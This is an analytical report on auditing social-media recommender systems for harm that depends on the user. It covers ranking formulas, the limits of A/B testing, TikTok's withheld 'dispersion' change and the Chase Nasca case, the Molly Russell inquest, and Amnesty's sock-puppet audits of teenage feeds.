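# Auditing recommender systems for harms that depend on the user

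## How feeds are ranked and when their harm depends on the user

A recommender system, also called a ranking system, is software that scores candidate posts for one user and orders that user's feed by score. TikTok's For You page, YouTube's home page and the default feeds of Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) all work this way. These feeds have to leave out almost everything people post. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), a policy brief on how to check such systems under EU law. Each user's feed is different, and normally only that user and the company can see it.

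Auditing a recommender system, from inside or outside the company, means finding out what it shows people and how that affects them. One familiar part of this work is looking for illegal posts and checking how the platform handled them. That approach fails for a video that doesn't affect most viewers but harms a few because they are ill, very young, or have already been shown many similar videos. The usual examples of such harm involve eating disorders, self-harm and suicide. We need to know how the ranking works to judge whether anyone can measure this harm or require a company to limit it.

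### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Ranking starts with automated moderation, which removes posts that break the platform's rules. The system then picks a pool of candidates for the user from what is left. YouTube engineers quoted by Meßmer and Degeling describe a pool of a few hundred videos, filled by several methods in parallel. One method finds videos on the same topic as something the user watched, and another finds videos that people often watched together with it. On X, the pool held roughly 1,500 posts in 2023, about half of them from accounts the user followed (Li and Gao, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, 2026). *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites the researcher Arvind Narayanan's summary of the idea, which is that the system looks at how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this post. A user can therefore get diet videos without having searched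 for them, just because people with a similar viewing history watched them.

Next, for each candidate, machine-learning models estimate what this user would do with it: the probability of a like, a comment or a share, and the likely number of seconds of watching. X's current system makes about sixty such predictions per post, by the count in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code that X published in August 2026. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

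S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

S is the score, each p is a prediction about one kind of behaviour, and each w is that behaviour's weight. TikTok's version became public in 2021, when Smith described an internal document in *How TikTok reads your mind* for The New York Times. The form Gizmodo reprinted adds four products, for liking, commenting, playing time and playing the video at all. The equation was described in the document as highly simplified, and the newspaper did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets one factor in each product as a prediction and the other as the value the company sets on that behaviour, which is consistent with what other platforms have published.

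The predictions are forecasts that can turn out wrong, while the weights are the company's judgement, as Li and Gao point out. Facebook once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Meßmer and Degeling report that users received less of both after Facebook backtracked. In X's published weights, a reply counts 5, a like 0.5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong, as JOPR explains.

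Take a short video of diet tips and two users, with invented numbers and only three kinds of behaviour.

| | Weight | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a share | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Expected seconds of watching | 0.1 | 6 | 25 |
| Score | | 0.74 | 2.54 |

User B is less likely than user A to like or share the video, yet B's score is more than three times as high because B tends to keep watching. If a cooking clip scores 1.2 for both, the feed shows A the cooking clip first and B the diet tips first. In a sum, plenty of one behaviour makes up for the absence of another, a property Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. With these weights, ten seconds of watching count as much as one certain like. The sum does not include B's reason for watching, so the table has 25 in that row whether B is planning meals or is ill and unable to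 look away.

Most platforms re-rank posts after scoring them. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. A final step penalises posts that are too similar to each other. TikTok lists a similarity check and a set of recommendation rules after the ranking step, and Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes a rule against runs of posts from one page or group. *Recommended Selves* notes that this sort of variety is usually good for long-term engagement too. X's adjustments work on one batch of posts at a time. A feed could satisfy rules like these every time it loads, with different authors and some mix of topics, and still show a user hundreds of videos on one theme in a week.

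The system then uses what the user watches or skips to rank the next round. Meta counts likes and comments as explicit signals and viewing a post as an implicit one, and uses both to predict what the user will find meaningful. Suppose B watches the diet video to the end and A swipes it away after two seconds. The estimate for the next diet video might rise to 28 seconds for B and drop to 4 for A, which puts their scores at 2.84 and 0.54. B now gets more diet videos and so has more chances to show interest in them, while A gets fewer and fewer. After some weeks, B's history shows someone who watches diet videos constantly, but an auditor cannot tell from the history alone how much of that interest B already had and how much the feed created.

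Users can push against this loop by stating a preference. TikTok (2023) says its system takes account of the content people would rather skip, and X's formula has negative weights for tapping "not interested", muting and blocking. But these signals require a deliberate action, whereas watching produces data every second, whether or not the user means anything by it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values, then compared the posts from accounts these people had chosen to follow with the posts in their For You feeds. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. This is decent evidence that engagement is a poor stand-in for what people want, but the study did not measure health.

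Much of X's ranking formula is public, and an auditor can learn from the code which behaviours the company chose to reward, but not what a particular fifteen-year-old saw or what came of it. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined an earlier release of some 615,000 lines and found 13 places where the running system depended on something X had left out, including the real values of the ranking weights. X has since published its weights, in the August 2026 release reported in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but the weights alone do not show how much a change in them alters the feed. The weight for a reply fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5.0, yet when Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation of the 2023 system, the order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order). The Knight First Amendment Institute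 had made a related point about the first release in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Doubling a post's score does not double its reach, and only the company could know the true figure, provided it had run the experiment.

### Harm that depends on who is watching

Context-dependent harm is harm that a post or sequence of posts causes to some users and not others, because of their state, age, history or the amount they have seen. Other content is harmful whoever views it, and child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. A platform can check uploads against databases of known images, as Meßmer and Degeling note, and needs no information about the viewer to do so. Moderators and classifiers sometimes misjudge whether other content breaks a platform's rules, but each mistake concerns one post, so a second reviewer can look at that post and correct the mistake.

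For context-dependent harm, which has no such object to examine, Meßmer and Degeling propose auditing scenarios. A scenario specifies the affected person, the harm, the part of the platform that contributes to it and the wider consequence. Their example is a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline shows an excessive amount of self-harm content. Changing any element changes the scenario, and without the crisis or the excess it may be harmless.

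The sources of such harm are worth keeping apart, because each calls for different data:

- The user's condition, such as an eating disorder, depression or a recent bereavement. An auditor needs to know something about the person's health.
- Age. Date of birth is simpler to record than a diagnosis, though users can lie about it.
- Accumulated exposure, the amount of similar material over days or months. This takes a full viewing record, since a sample of posts will not do.
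- Order of exposure. Twenty sad videos scattered over a month may be a different experience from the same twenty in a row at two in the morning, and only a record with times can tell these apart.

An athlete preparing for a competition might pick up a tip from the diet video and move on, but the same video may worsen the illness of someone with an eating disorder. *Vulnerable by Design* (Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same example, in which dieting videos may be harmless to many users but could harm people with a diagnosed eating disorder who see too many of them. The harm in that example depends on both the user's condition and the number of videos they see.

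The third viewer has no diagnosis, and the video is the 300th of its kind they have watched that week. At thirty seconds each, 300 videos take two and a half hours, or a little over twenty minutes a day, so the viewer need not be an extreme user. If the week harms this person, nobody can attribute the harm to the 300th video, which is no worse than the first, and deleting it would leave the other 299. The third viewer could even be the athlete, in which case the first verdict no longer holds.

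The definition separates cases that would look the same if we judged only the video, but it is very wide. A wedding video can hurt someone whose marriage has just ended, but nobody proposes to regulate wedding videos. To work as a legal standard, the definition would need further conditions, at least on how severe and likely the harm is and whether the company could have foreseen it.

Nyhan and colleagues object that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and Britain's Online Safety Act define vulnerability by the user's characteristics (age, disability, sex, ethnic origin). On that reading, neither people with eating disorders nor healthy people worn down by the feed explicitly count as vulnerable. Drawing on the legal theorist Martha Fineman, Nyhan and colleagues argue that a system's design can make anyone vulnerable. Their argument is conceptual and brings little new data, but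 an auditor who accepts it has to check the feeds of heavy users with no known risk factor as well as those of recognised groups. A company can only respond to users' condition and age, but its own software partly determines how much they see and in what order.

One possible remedy is to include the user's condition in the score. *First, do no harm* (2026) proposes roughly this for suicide prevention, on the grounds that a system which ranks by the probability of a click treats all engaging content as suitable. Its adjustment, RankAid, weighs an estimate of the user's vulnerability against the psychological risk of each item. It moves risky items down for high-risk users, however engaging those items are, and moves supportive material up. This requires the platform to work out who is suicidal. It may well be able to, since online behaviour reveals a good deal about emotions and substance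 use, as *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) notes, but the same inference could also steer harmful material towards the people most susceptible to it.

Recommenders are also likely to confuse helpful videos with harmful ones. Videos about recovering from an eating disorder share words, images and viewers with videos that promote the disorder. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) warns that recommenders struggle to tell the two apart and that the resulting recommendations can lead to relapse. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) tests whether TikTok's feed separates users who express distress from users who look for help, or treats both as having one interest in mental health. A filter that ignored this difference would block the videos that the second group is looking for.

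### Exposure, outcome and effect

Exposure is what the feed showed a user, in what amount and order. An outcome is what happened to the user, such as distress, lost sleep or self-harm. Either can be on record without the other, and even a record of both leaves open whether one caused the other. The effect of a ranking on a user is a difference between two outcomes:

effect = outcome under this ranking − outcome under another ranking

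Suppose user B sleeps five hours a night with the present feed and would have slept six and a half with a chronological feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the present one takes away an hour and a half of sleep. Compared with a third design, which caps diet videos and would have allowed six hours, it takes away one hour. The size of the harm therefore depends on the alternative, and anyone who says that a feed "causes" lost sleep should specify what they are comparing it with. A more serious problem is that B experiences only one of these feeds, so nobody can observe how long B would have slept with the others.

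Comparing B with other people does not solve this problem. Suppose an auditor finds that users who see many distressing videos are more distressed than users who see few. The videos may have upset them, or they may already have been upset and watched such videos for longer, so the loop supplied more. Probably both happened at once, and data from a single point in time cannot show how much each contributed.

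Companies' standard way around this problem is the A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, the two groups in a large test are similar in everything else, including how distressed they were at the start, so a difference in their average outcomes is the average effect of the change. In a longer-running form of the test, the company keeps a randomly chosen holdout group on an old or alternative version, for months if necessary, to measure slow effects that a two-week test would miss.

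The effects a company can measure in an experiment depend on what it randomises. X's published code contains a holdout mechanism, switched off by default, that sorts each pair of one post and one viewer into one of a hundred groups and can withhold a set percentage of the pairs. Such a test can show what happens when a viewer misses a given post. It would be of little use for measuring the effects of accumulated exposure, because every user would lose a small random share of their feed and nobody would spend a month with a different one. To study the effect of seeing hundreds of diet videos, a company has to assign whole users to different feeds.

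A feed's measured effect can also depend on whether users are switched onto the algorithm or off it. Nature Asia summarises an experiment in which Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching users to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved them towards more conservative policy priorities, but switching users to the chronological feed changed their views very little. The experiment studied political opinion rather than health, but if harm to health behaves the same way, a test that removes the algorithm from long-standing users could find almost no effect even where the feed had harmed them earlier.

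Then there is the average. Suppose a company changes its ranking and the well-being of 98% of users rises by 0.02 points on some scale, while that of the other 2% falls by 0.5 points. The mean change is

0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0196 − 0.0100 = +0.0096

An analyst who looks only at the mean will report a slight improvement of 0.0096 points per user and ship the change. But among a million users, 20,000 are now worse off, and each lost twenty-five times as much as any other user gained. The test was sound and the mean is correct, but averaging over everyone hides the harm to these few. Nor can the analyst use statistics to decide whether the majority's total gain of 19,600 points justifies the minority's total loss of 10,000.

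The analyst can estimate subgroup effects, the average effects on particular kinds of user. In this example the subgroup effect is minus 0.5 for the 2%, which is hard to overlook. But the analyst must be able to identify the group before the test starts, for example from users' ages or a question about past eating disorders, and the sample must contain enough of its members. If the people who suffer have no recorded trait in common, no subgroup will isolate them. It may then help to compare how many users in each version fall below a danger threshold. Even this can miss harm, because the count stays the same if a ranking pushes some people below the threshold and lifts as many others above it. No A/B test, however large, can establish what the feed did to one named person, which is usually what a family in court wants to know.

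### Duties to take steps and duties to get results

Rules for feeds can impose process duties or outcome duties. A process duty requires a company to carry out steps, such as a risk assessment, whatever the result. A company meets an outcome duty only if it keeps down harm or a measured risk of harm. Similarly, a food safety law can either require a factory to keep a hygiene plan or set a limit on the bacteria in the product.

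The DSA emphasises process. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and mitigate their systemic risks, including risks to public health and to minors, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor. A regulator can check much of this from documents, including whether the company wrote an assessment, whether it covered the feed, and what the company decided to change. The company also controls whether it complies. But a firm can do all the paperwork and leave its users no safer. Meßmer and Degeling warn of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise their existing practices, and they blame the lack of concrete guidelines for how to run an audit. The duty to mitigate goes beyond paperwork, since a measure that mitigates nothing is hard to defend, but someone then has to find out whether the measure worked.

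An outcome duty directly addresses the harm people care about and lets engineers choose how to reduce it. But it is subject to all the measurement problems described above. Teenagers get ill for many reasons, so counting the ill teenagers on a platform doesn't measure the platform's effect. A fair standard would have to be based on that effect, which requires a comparison, and on subgroups, which requires health or age data that the company may not have and perhaps should not. An outcome duty also discourages companies from measuring harm, because they would be liable for what they found.

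A legislator could combine the two, for instance by requiring a company to keep a holdout group and act on the results. For such a rule to work, someone must be able to measure harm that depends on the user well enough to attribute it to a particular ranking, and a regulator or court must be able to hold the company to a duty to limit that harm.

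## Two teenagers' viewing records and TikTok's withheld safety change

In March 2023 TikTok staff wrote a 14-page review of the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who had died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok handed the document over in litigation, where it is under court seal, but the journalist Olivia Carville obtained it and reported its contents in Bloomberg Businessweek in August 2026. The reviewers sorted the videos Nasca saw in his last two weeks by theme. They also recorded that his account was in an experiment and that TikTok had deliberately withheld a new safety change from it.

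### What the reviewers counted

Nasca saw 7,563 videos in those two weeks. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, 73% of them (about 5,500) had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rule, and almost 10% (about 750) broke TikTok's rules. The remaining 1,300 or so were about other things. Nasca averaged 540 videos a day, which would have taken an hour and a half even at ten seconds each.

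*Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the 750 videos broke rules against normalising suicide or self-harm. These were an ordinary failure of moderation, since a moderator looking at any one of them should have removed it. The same moderator would have approved the other 6,800, correctly under the rules. Even if moderation had been perfect, 5,500 of those 6,800 videos (81%) would still have been sad or troubled, so the feed would have been shorter and more concentrated. In practice, the ranking system would have filled the gaps with its next-best candidates, which after weeks of such viewing would probably have been similar videos.

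The 73% figure needs careful interpretation because sadness is a broad category that could include both a song about a break-up and a video about despair, and TikTok's own staff did the sorting. The published figures also don't include a comparison with other 16-year-olds. But the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its reviewers described what the account received as an "onslaught".

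### The change that 15 million people did not get

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop the feed from showing users too many videos on themes that are allowed but may be harmful when repeated. TikTok calls this kind of limit "dispersion", and how well it works today is at issue in the EU's case against the feed. About 90% of American users got the new version. TikTok kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old one for up to a year, in what its staff called a "backtest".

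*Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok selected Nasca's account at random on 25 January 2022, less than a month before he died. The reviewers wrote that the company's "filter bubble prevention strategies" had not taken effect on him "by design". They described the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics, meaning that TikTok wanted to know whether a safer feed would make people use the app less.

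Because TikTok had assigned users at random, it could have compared the same groups to measure harm. Exposure would have been easiest to compare, because TikTok already logs what it shows people. It could have counted the users in each group whose feed was more than half sad or troubled videos for a week. Comparing outcomes would have taken more work, because TikTok would have needed surveys about mood and sleep, or health records that a video app does not normally hold.

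The size and length of a holdout matter a great deal for rare outcomes. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users a year are admitted to hospital after self-harm (an invented rate). A holdout of 15 million would have about 1,500 admissions a year. Chance alone moves such a count by roughly its square root, here 39, and analysts usually look for a difference of at least twice that. A rise of about 80 admissions, or 5%, would stand out against the rate among the other 135 million users.

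TikTok's reviewers recommended cutting the control group to under 1% and the test to seven days. Even at 1%, by their count, at least 1.8 million Americans would have gone without the change. At the invented rate, 1.8 million people would have three or four admissions in a week, and the true rate would have to about double before anyone noticed. A week is also very short for harm that builds up. The smaller test would put far fewer people at risk and still measure time spent in the app well, but it could hardly detect the harm that the safety change was meant to prevent.

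Nobody outside TikTok seems to know whether the company looked for a harm result in the original test. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for one in an August 2026 letter (Blackburn and Blumenthal). They put 13 questions to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, and to Adam Presser, who runs its American spin-off, with a deadline of 1 September. They requested the number and ages of the minors in each group, every metric TikTok had used, and any risk assessment from before the test. In their ninth question, they asked what the experiment had found about how well the change reduced exposure to harmful repetitive content. Even a full answer would cover only what people saw, and the senators would still need survey or health data to learn how the content affected them.

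TikTok did not respond when Carville asked about the letter. For the original story, a spokesperson had expressed sympathy for bereaved families and said the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". The Next Web reports that TikTok also described the 2022 test as routine and said it had since refined its testing.

### New York's "placebo" allegations

The holdout has since become evidence in a lawsuit. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, sued TikTok in 2024 under a state anti-fraud law, accusing it of misleading the public about how well safety tools such as "Refresh" work (City & State, 2024). The suit survived TikTok's motion to dismiss in May 2025. James filed an expanded complaint in August 2026, and a judge unsealed it in October.

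*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) describes a further allegation about "Algo Refresh", a tool that is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of people who turned it on, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing. People in these "ghost" or "placebo" groups believed they had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working tool to see how it affected time on the site and advertising revenue. The state also claims that the working version made only a temporary change, although TikTok told users that it reset the algorithm.

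The experimental design makes sense. People who reset their feeds are probably unhappier with them than people who don't, so comparing those two groups would show little about the tool. Randomly assigning the working and dummy versions among people who have all pressed the button avoids that problem. It also separates the effect of a new feed from the effect of believing the feed is new. But patients in a drug trial know they may get the placebo and agree to it. According to New York, TikTok's users didn't know about the test, and all of them had just stated a preference for different videos. The complaint says a product manager at the company objected in an internal chat that the tool was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

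TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court filings, and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) quotes a filing about the 2021 holdout in which the company confirmed running tests where some traffic "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. James says TikTok gave those users an experience it had "made less safe by design". Neither Jones nor Claims Journal reports any answer from TikTok to the senators.

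One defence of the test is that people in the holdout were no less safe than before the change existed, even if the change made the other 90% of users safer. That defence depends on their never having had the change, and accounts differ on this. The Next Web describes TikTok holding people on the old version, whereas Jones writes that the company turned safety features off on their accounts. Nasca entered the test in January 2022, and TikTok had changed the algorithm the year before. If his account had the protection for some weeks and then lost it, "continued to receive the original experience" does not describe what happened to him. The senators asked for the start and end dates of each experiment, which would help settle this.

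New York's fraud claim may not depend much on whether the feed made anyone ill, because a court can find that TikTok deceived people about a tool without deciding that question.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

A British coroner did reach a finding about the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. The inquest ended on 30 September 2022. An inquest establishes how someone died and cannot hold a company liable, but a coroner can demand evidence, which in this case took years to get. Meta, which owns Instagram, first disclosed material in September 2020, covering only posts that Russell had saved, liked or shared, according to *A family’s battle against the tech giants* by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented her family. More than 1,200 further posts, including some of the most distressing, arrived in August 2022, less than a month before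 the hearings, the firm wrote in *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022). Pinterest was more forthcoming and also provided the pins Russell had clicked on or merely scrolled past, a lawyer for the family told The Quint.

The Instagram figures, from the day-by-day account in the Molly Rose Foundation's *Molly’s Inquest*, look very different from Nasca's.

| | Chase Nasca, TikTok | Molly Russell, Instagram |
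|---|---|---|
| Period | Last two weeks | Last six months |
| What the total covers | Videos he saw | Posts she saved, shared or liked |
| Total | 7,563 | 16,300 |
| Themes in question | Sadness, mental-health struggles and similar | Depression, self-harm or suicide |
| Share | 73%, plus almost 10% in breach of the rules | 13% (2,100 posts) |

Nobody can work out from these numbers what share of the posts Instagram showed Russell were about self-harm, so we can't conclude that her feed was much milder. The themes counted for her are narrower, and the period is about thirteen times as long, so a bad fortnight could disappear in the average. Most importantly, the Instagram total of 16,300 counts engagement, so it omits any distressing video she watched to the end without tapping anything, even though a ranking system could have learned from it.

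Judging posts one by one produced much the same result as in Nasca's case. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, told the inquest that the vast majority of the posts had been safe, but conceded that two of those shown in court broke Instagram's rules. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest accepted that the site had not been safe at the time. The court also saw an email in which Pinterest had offered Russell "10 depression pins you might like". That email is better evidence about recommendation than any of the totals, because the company's software plainly chose the pins.

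In October 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, recorded in a *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Walker) that Russell, who had depression, died after harming herself, and that she was also suffering from "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the material she viewed had probably harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". The harm he described was largely context-dependent, because he tied it to her existing depression and to the vulnerability that came with her age.

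Walker was more guarded about the algorithms. He found that they had led "in some circumstances" to "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which the platforms had selected without Russell asking for them. Such periods, "if involving this content", were likely to have had a negative effect on her. The finding on causation therefore concerns the material she viewed, whether she looked for it or the software supplied it. Walker didn't estimate what would have happened with a different ranking, and an inquest had no means to do so.

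### What one person's record can prove

A complete log proves exactly which videos a user was shown, when, and in what order. TikTok had such a log for Nasca, while Russell's family had to piece hers together from whatever the companies agreed to release. Walker recommended that the government consider requiring platforms to retain the material that children view. Without it, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what a child saw.

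The viewing log alone cannot establish causation, because Nasca may already have been in distress when the sad videos began to accumulate. Blackburn rejects this, and in an interview with Carville she described him as a happy boy with no mental health issues before that short period. If medical records and people who knew him support her account, the alternative explanation is much weaker.

In Russell's case, other evidence filled part of the gap. Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist who reviewed the material as an independent expert, said it would "certainly affect her" and had made her feel more hopeless. According to Planet Radio's *Social media and online suicide content contributed to Molly Russell's death*, the family's lawyer, Oliver Sanders, told the court that her own notes repeated the language of the posts almost word for word. That is quite strong evidence that the posts had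 influenced her thinking, but weaker evidence of how much they added to an illness she already had. "More than minimal" would still be accurate if the illness had caused most of the harm.

If TikTok has kept the data, it could check whether the share of sad videos in Nasca's feed rose after 25 January. It could also find accounts with viewing histories like his on that date, and compare those in the holdout with those that had the new version. Since the assignment was random, the average difference would show how much the withheld change reduced the share of sad videos for users like him. If the change cut the share from 73% to 70%, withholding it can hardly have mattered, but a cut to 20% would make the decision to withhold it look very serious.

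Even then, one could only estimate the probability that the missing change caused his death. If an outcome is r times as common in the holdout as among other users, the missing change accounts for roughly (r − 1)/r of the holdout's cases. At r = 1.05, the smallest increase detectable in the invented example, that is about one case in 21, and nobody could tell which one. The missing change is more likely than not to have caused a typical case only when r exceeds 2. *The Tort of Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (Konstantino, 2024) argues that internal A/B tests could let plaintiffs prove causation as well as what a company knew. The tests could prove causation, though, only if the company had recorded a harm outcome and the effect was large.

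In May 2023, two months after the review, TikTok told Congress in writing that it did not believe use of the platform had caused users to commit suicide. The review does not refute that statement, but TikTok's answers left out the backtest, which might have helped to check it. Nasca's parents sued for wrongful death in 2023, and a judge dismissed the case under Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Their appeal is pending.

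### Withholding a protection in order to test it

The best reason for having a control group is that safety changes can fail. A limit on sad videos might do nothing, or it might also interrupt the recovery videos that somebody depends on. Blackburn and Blumenthal accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice. In their letter, they cite disclosures from a Kentucky lawsuit indicating that TikTok executives knew certain safety tools were ineffective but found them useful as talking points. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell such tools from ones that protect people.

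Doctors also withhold promising treatments from control groups, but only when they are genuinely unsure which treatment is better and the patients consent. An independent committee can usually stop a large trial early. The senators write that TikTok did not disclose its holdout when it announced in December 2021 that it was testing such changes. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* calls the 90/10 split odd, because a company would normally try a new feature on a small group first, and suggests that TikTok already expected the change to work. That is plausible, but TikTok could have been confident that the change would break up runs of sad videos without knowing whether it would make anyone feel better. Such doubt would justify an experiment only if the experiment measured how people feel, and the reported purpose was to measure use. As far as anyone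 outside the company can tell, TikTok left 15 million people at risk to measure the change's effect on engagement.

A former trust and safety team leader at TikTok, who had not known about the test, told Bloomberg that the control group was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. Excluding minors would have protected them, but it would have left TikTok with no randomised evidence on the users it had most reason to worry about. TikTok could only have compared those users before and after the safety change, and anything else that changed in those months could have distorted the comparison.

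A company can also choose a design in between. It can launch a change in random order over a few weeks, so that everyone gets it soon and those still waiting serve as a control. Or it can keep a longer holdout with a rescue rule, under which any account whose feed is more than half sad or troubled for three days moves to the safer version at once. The number of accounts in each group that cross that threshold would then be a more direct measure of harm than daily use. Based on the published figures, Nasca's account would have crossed it. A regulator that ordered holdouts as a remedy could require such a rule. The rule would make it impossible to measure how months of such a feed affect someone's health, but that is an acceptable limitation when some of the participants are children and none of them has agreed to take part.

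## Test accounts that pose as vulnerable teenagers on TikTok

The viewing records of Nasca and Russell became public only through a lawsuit and an inquest. An auditor can instead open new accounts, make them behave like a certain kind of teenager and record what TikTok shows them. Researchers call these test accounts sock puppets. The company doesn't have to cooperate, and the auditor can change one thing about the viewer and see how the feed changes, which isn't possible with a real person's log.

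### How to run a test account

1. Choose a persona, for example a 13-year-old in France who is drawn to sad videos. This choice limits what the audit can find. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, point out that auditors have to decide in advance which bias they are looking for.
2. Create the accounts. Each one needs its own email address and date of birth, a wiped or simulated phone, and an internet connection that appears to come from the right country.
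3. Fix the rules of behaviour, such as watching every sad video twice and swiping past the rest within two seconds. A person can follow the rules by hand. A program can run for longer, but it needs some way to recognise a sad video, such as hashtags or a language model.
4. Record every video the feed offers, including the skipped ones.
5. Label the videos by theme, preferably with several reviewers who work independently.
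6. Compare the results with control accounts that differ in one respect and run at the same time from the same place. Otherwise the auditor may mistake whatever TikTok was showing everyone that week for a response to the persona.

The comparison in the last step produces the main result:

response of the feed = share of the theme in the persona's feed − share in the control's feed

This comparison has the same form as the effect of a ranking on a user, but with exposure in place of the outcome. Because the auditor decides what each account does, a large enough difference between their feeds supports the claim that a particular behaviour caused TikTok to show more of a theme.

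### Amnesty's accounts in four countries

For Amnesty International's *Driven Into the Darkness* (2023), the human rights organisation and two technical partners set up 40 automated accounts, 20 in the United States and 20 in Kenya, all with a declared age of 13. Each account ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. The program watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a set list, and skipped it otherwise. It never liked, commented, searched or followed, so as to avoid promoting harmful posts to other users. The accounts followed four sets of rules:

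- Broad interest: 150 terms related to mental health.
- Narrowing interest: the same 150 terms for the first half of the experiment, then only 64 terms linked to depression and self-harm.
- Mixed interest: the 150 terms plus 480 general ones, such as comedy and travel.
- Control: the 480 general terms only.

Between the fifth and eighth days, 40% to 55% of the videos shown to the first two American groups included a mental-health term. The share stayed below 1% in the American mixed group. Three of the five American control accounts saw 2% to 4%, more than the mixed accounts, which suggests that differences of a few points between groups mean little. The mixed result is reassuring for teenagers with many interests. However, these accounts had three times as many general terms to respond to, and TikTok probably has far more videos about pets and travel than about depression.

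Accounts that followed identical rules received different feeds. Of the five American accounts with a broad interest, four had peaks above 60% and one never reached 45%. Some accounts reached their first peak after 500 or 600 videos, others after 1,500 to 2,000. In the American narrowing group, the share fell once the program switched to the shorter list. For four of the group's five accounts, fewer than 1% of recommendations carried one of the 64 terms, so the program skipped nearly everything and gave TikTok little information about the account's interests.

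Three reviewers also looked at each of 540 videos from four of the accounts and rated 27% as potentially harmful. That share rose from 17% on the first day to 44% on the tenth. Almost half of the potentially harmful videos (68 of 147) showed people describing their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Only 20 romanticised or trivialised these problems, encouraged them or announced plans. So any harm from most of this material would depend on context, and some viewers may find it helpful.

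Amnesty International's headline claim is that after five or six hours, almost one video in two was both related to mental health and potentially harmful. Its own labels suggest a slightly lower figure. The reviewers labelled 62% of the videos with a listed term as potentially harmful, and 18% of those without one. If half the videos in a feed have a listed term, about 40% are potentially harmful (0.5 × 62% + 0.5 × 18%).

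Researchers who scrolled by hand got results much faster, because they could react to music, captions and mood as well as hashtags. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher repeated the manual test in France in July and August 2025 with accounts posing as two girls and one boy, again with a declared age of 13.

| Account run by hand | When the feed turned | Videos about mental health after that |
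|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 2023 | Minute 12 | 58% |
| United States, 2023 | 20th video, in under 3 minutes | 57% |
| Kenya, 2023 | Minute 20 | 72% |
| France, three accounts, 2025 | Minutes 15 to 20 | Almost all, with up to half sad or depressive |

TikTok showed all three French accounts videos about sadness or disillusionment in the first five minutes, before the accounts had signalled any preference. It showed two of them videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third in under three hours.

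To measure the response more exactly, the French study also used 12 automated accounts. Researchers copied the viewing history of one hand-run account onto new accounts in five lengths, from 150 to nearly 400 videos. They used two accounts for each length and the rest as a baseline. The copies watched each video for as long as the original had. After half an hour, the program requested about 200 recommendations per account without watching or skipping any, so that the measurement would not alter the feed.

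When watched sad videos made up 4.9% of the copied history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad or depressive. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were. The response to videos about self-harm was weaker, and the highest combined share was 21.4%, well below the share on the hand-run accounts. Some of the original videos had disappeared by then, and a real phone may send TikTok more information than the automated set-up did.

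Amnesty International concludes that the feed multiplies sad content. But the 4.9% is a share of the whole copied history, including videos the account had skipped, so sad videos were a larger share of what it chose to watch. The result is good evidence that the feed recommends more sad videos to an account that chooses to watch them, but weaker evidence that it recommends them in a higher proportion than the account chose.

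### Did the design decide the result?

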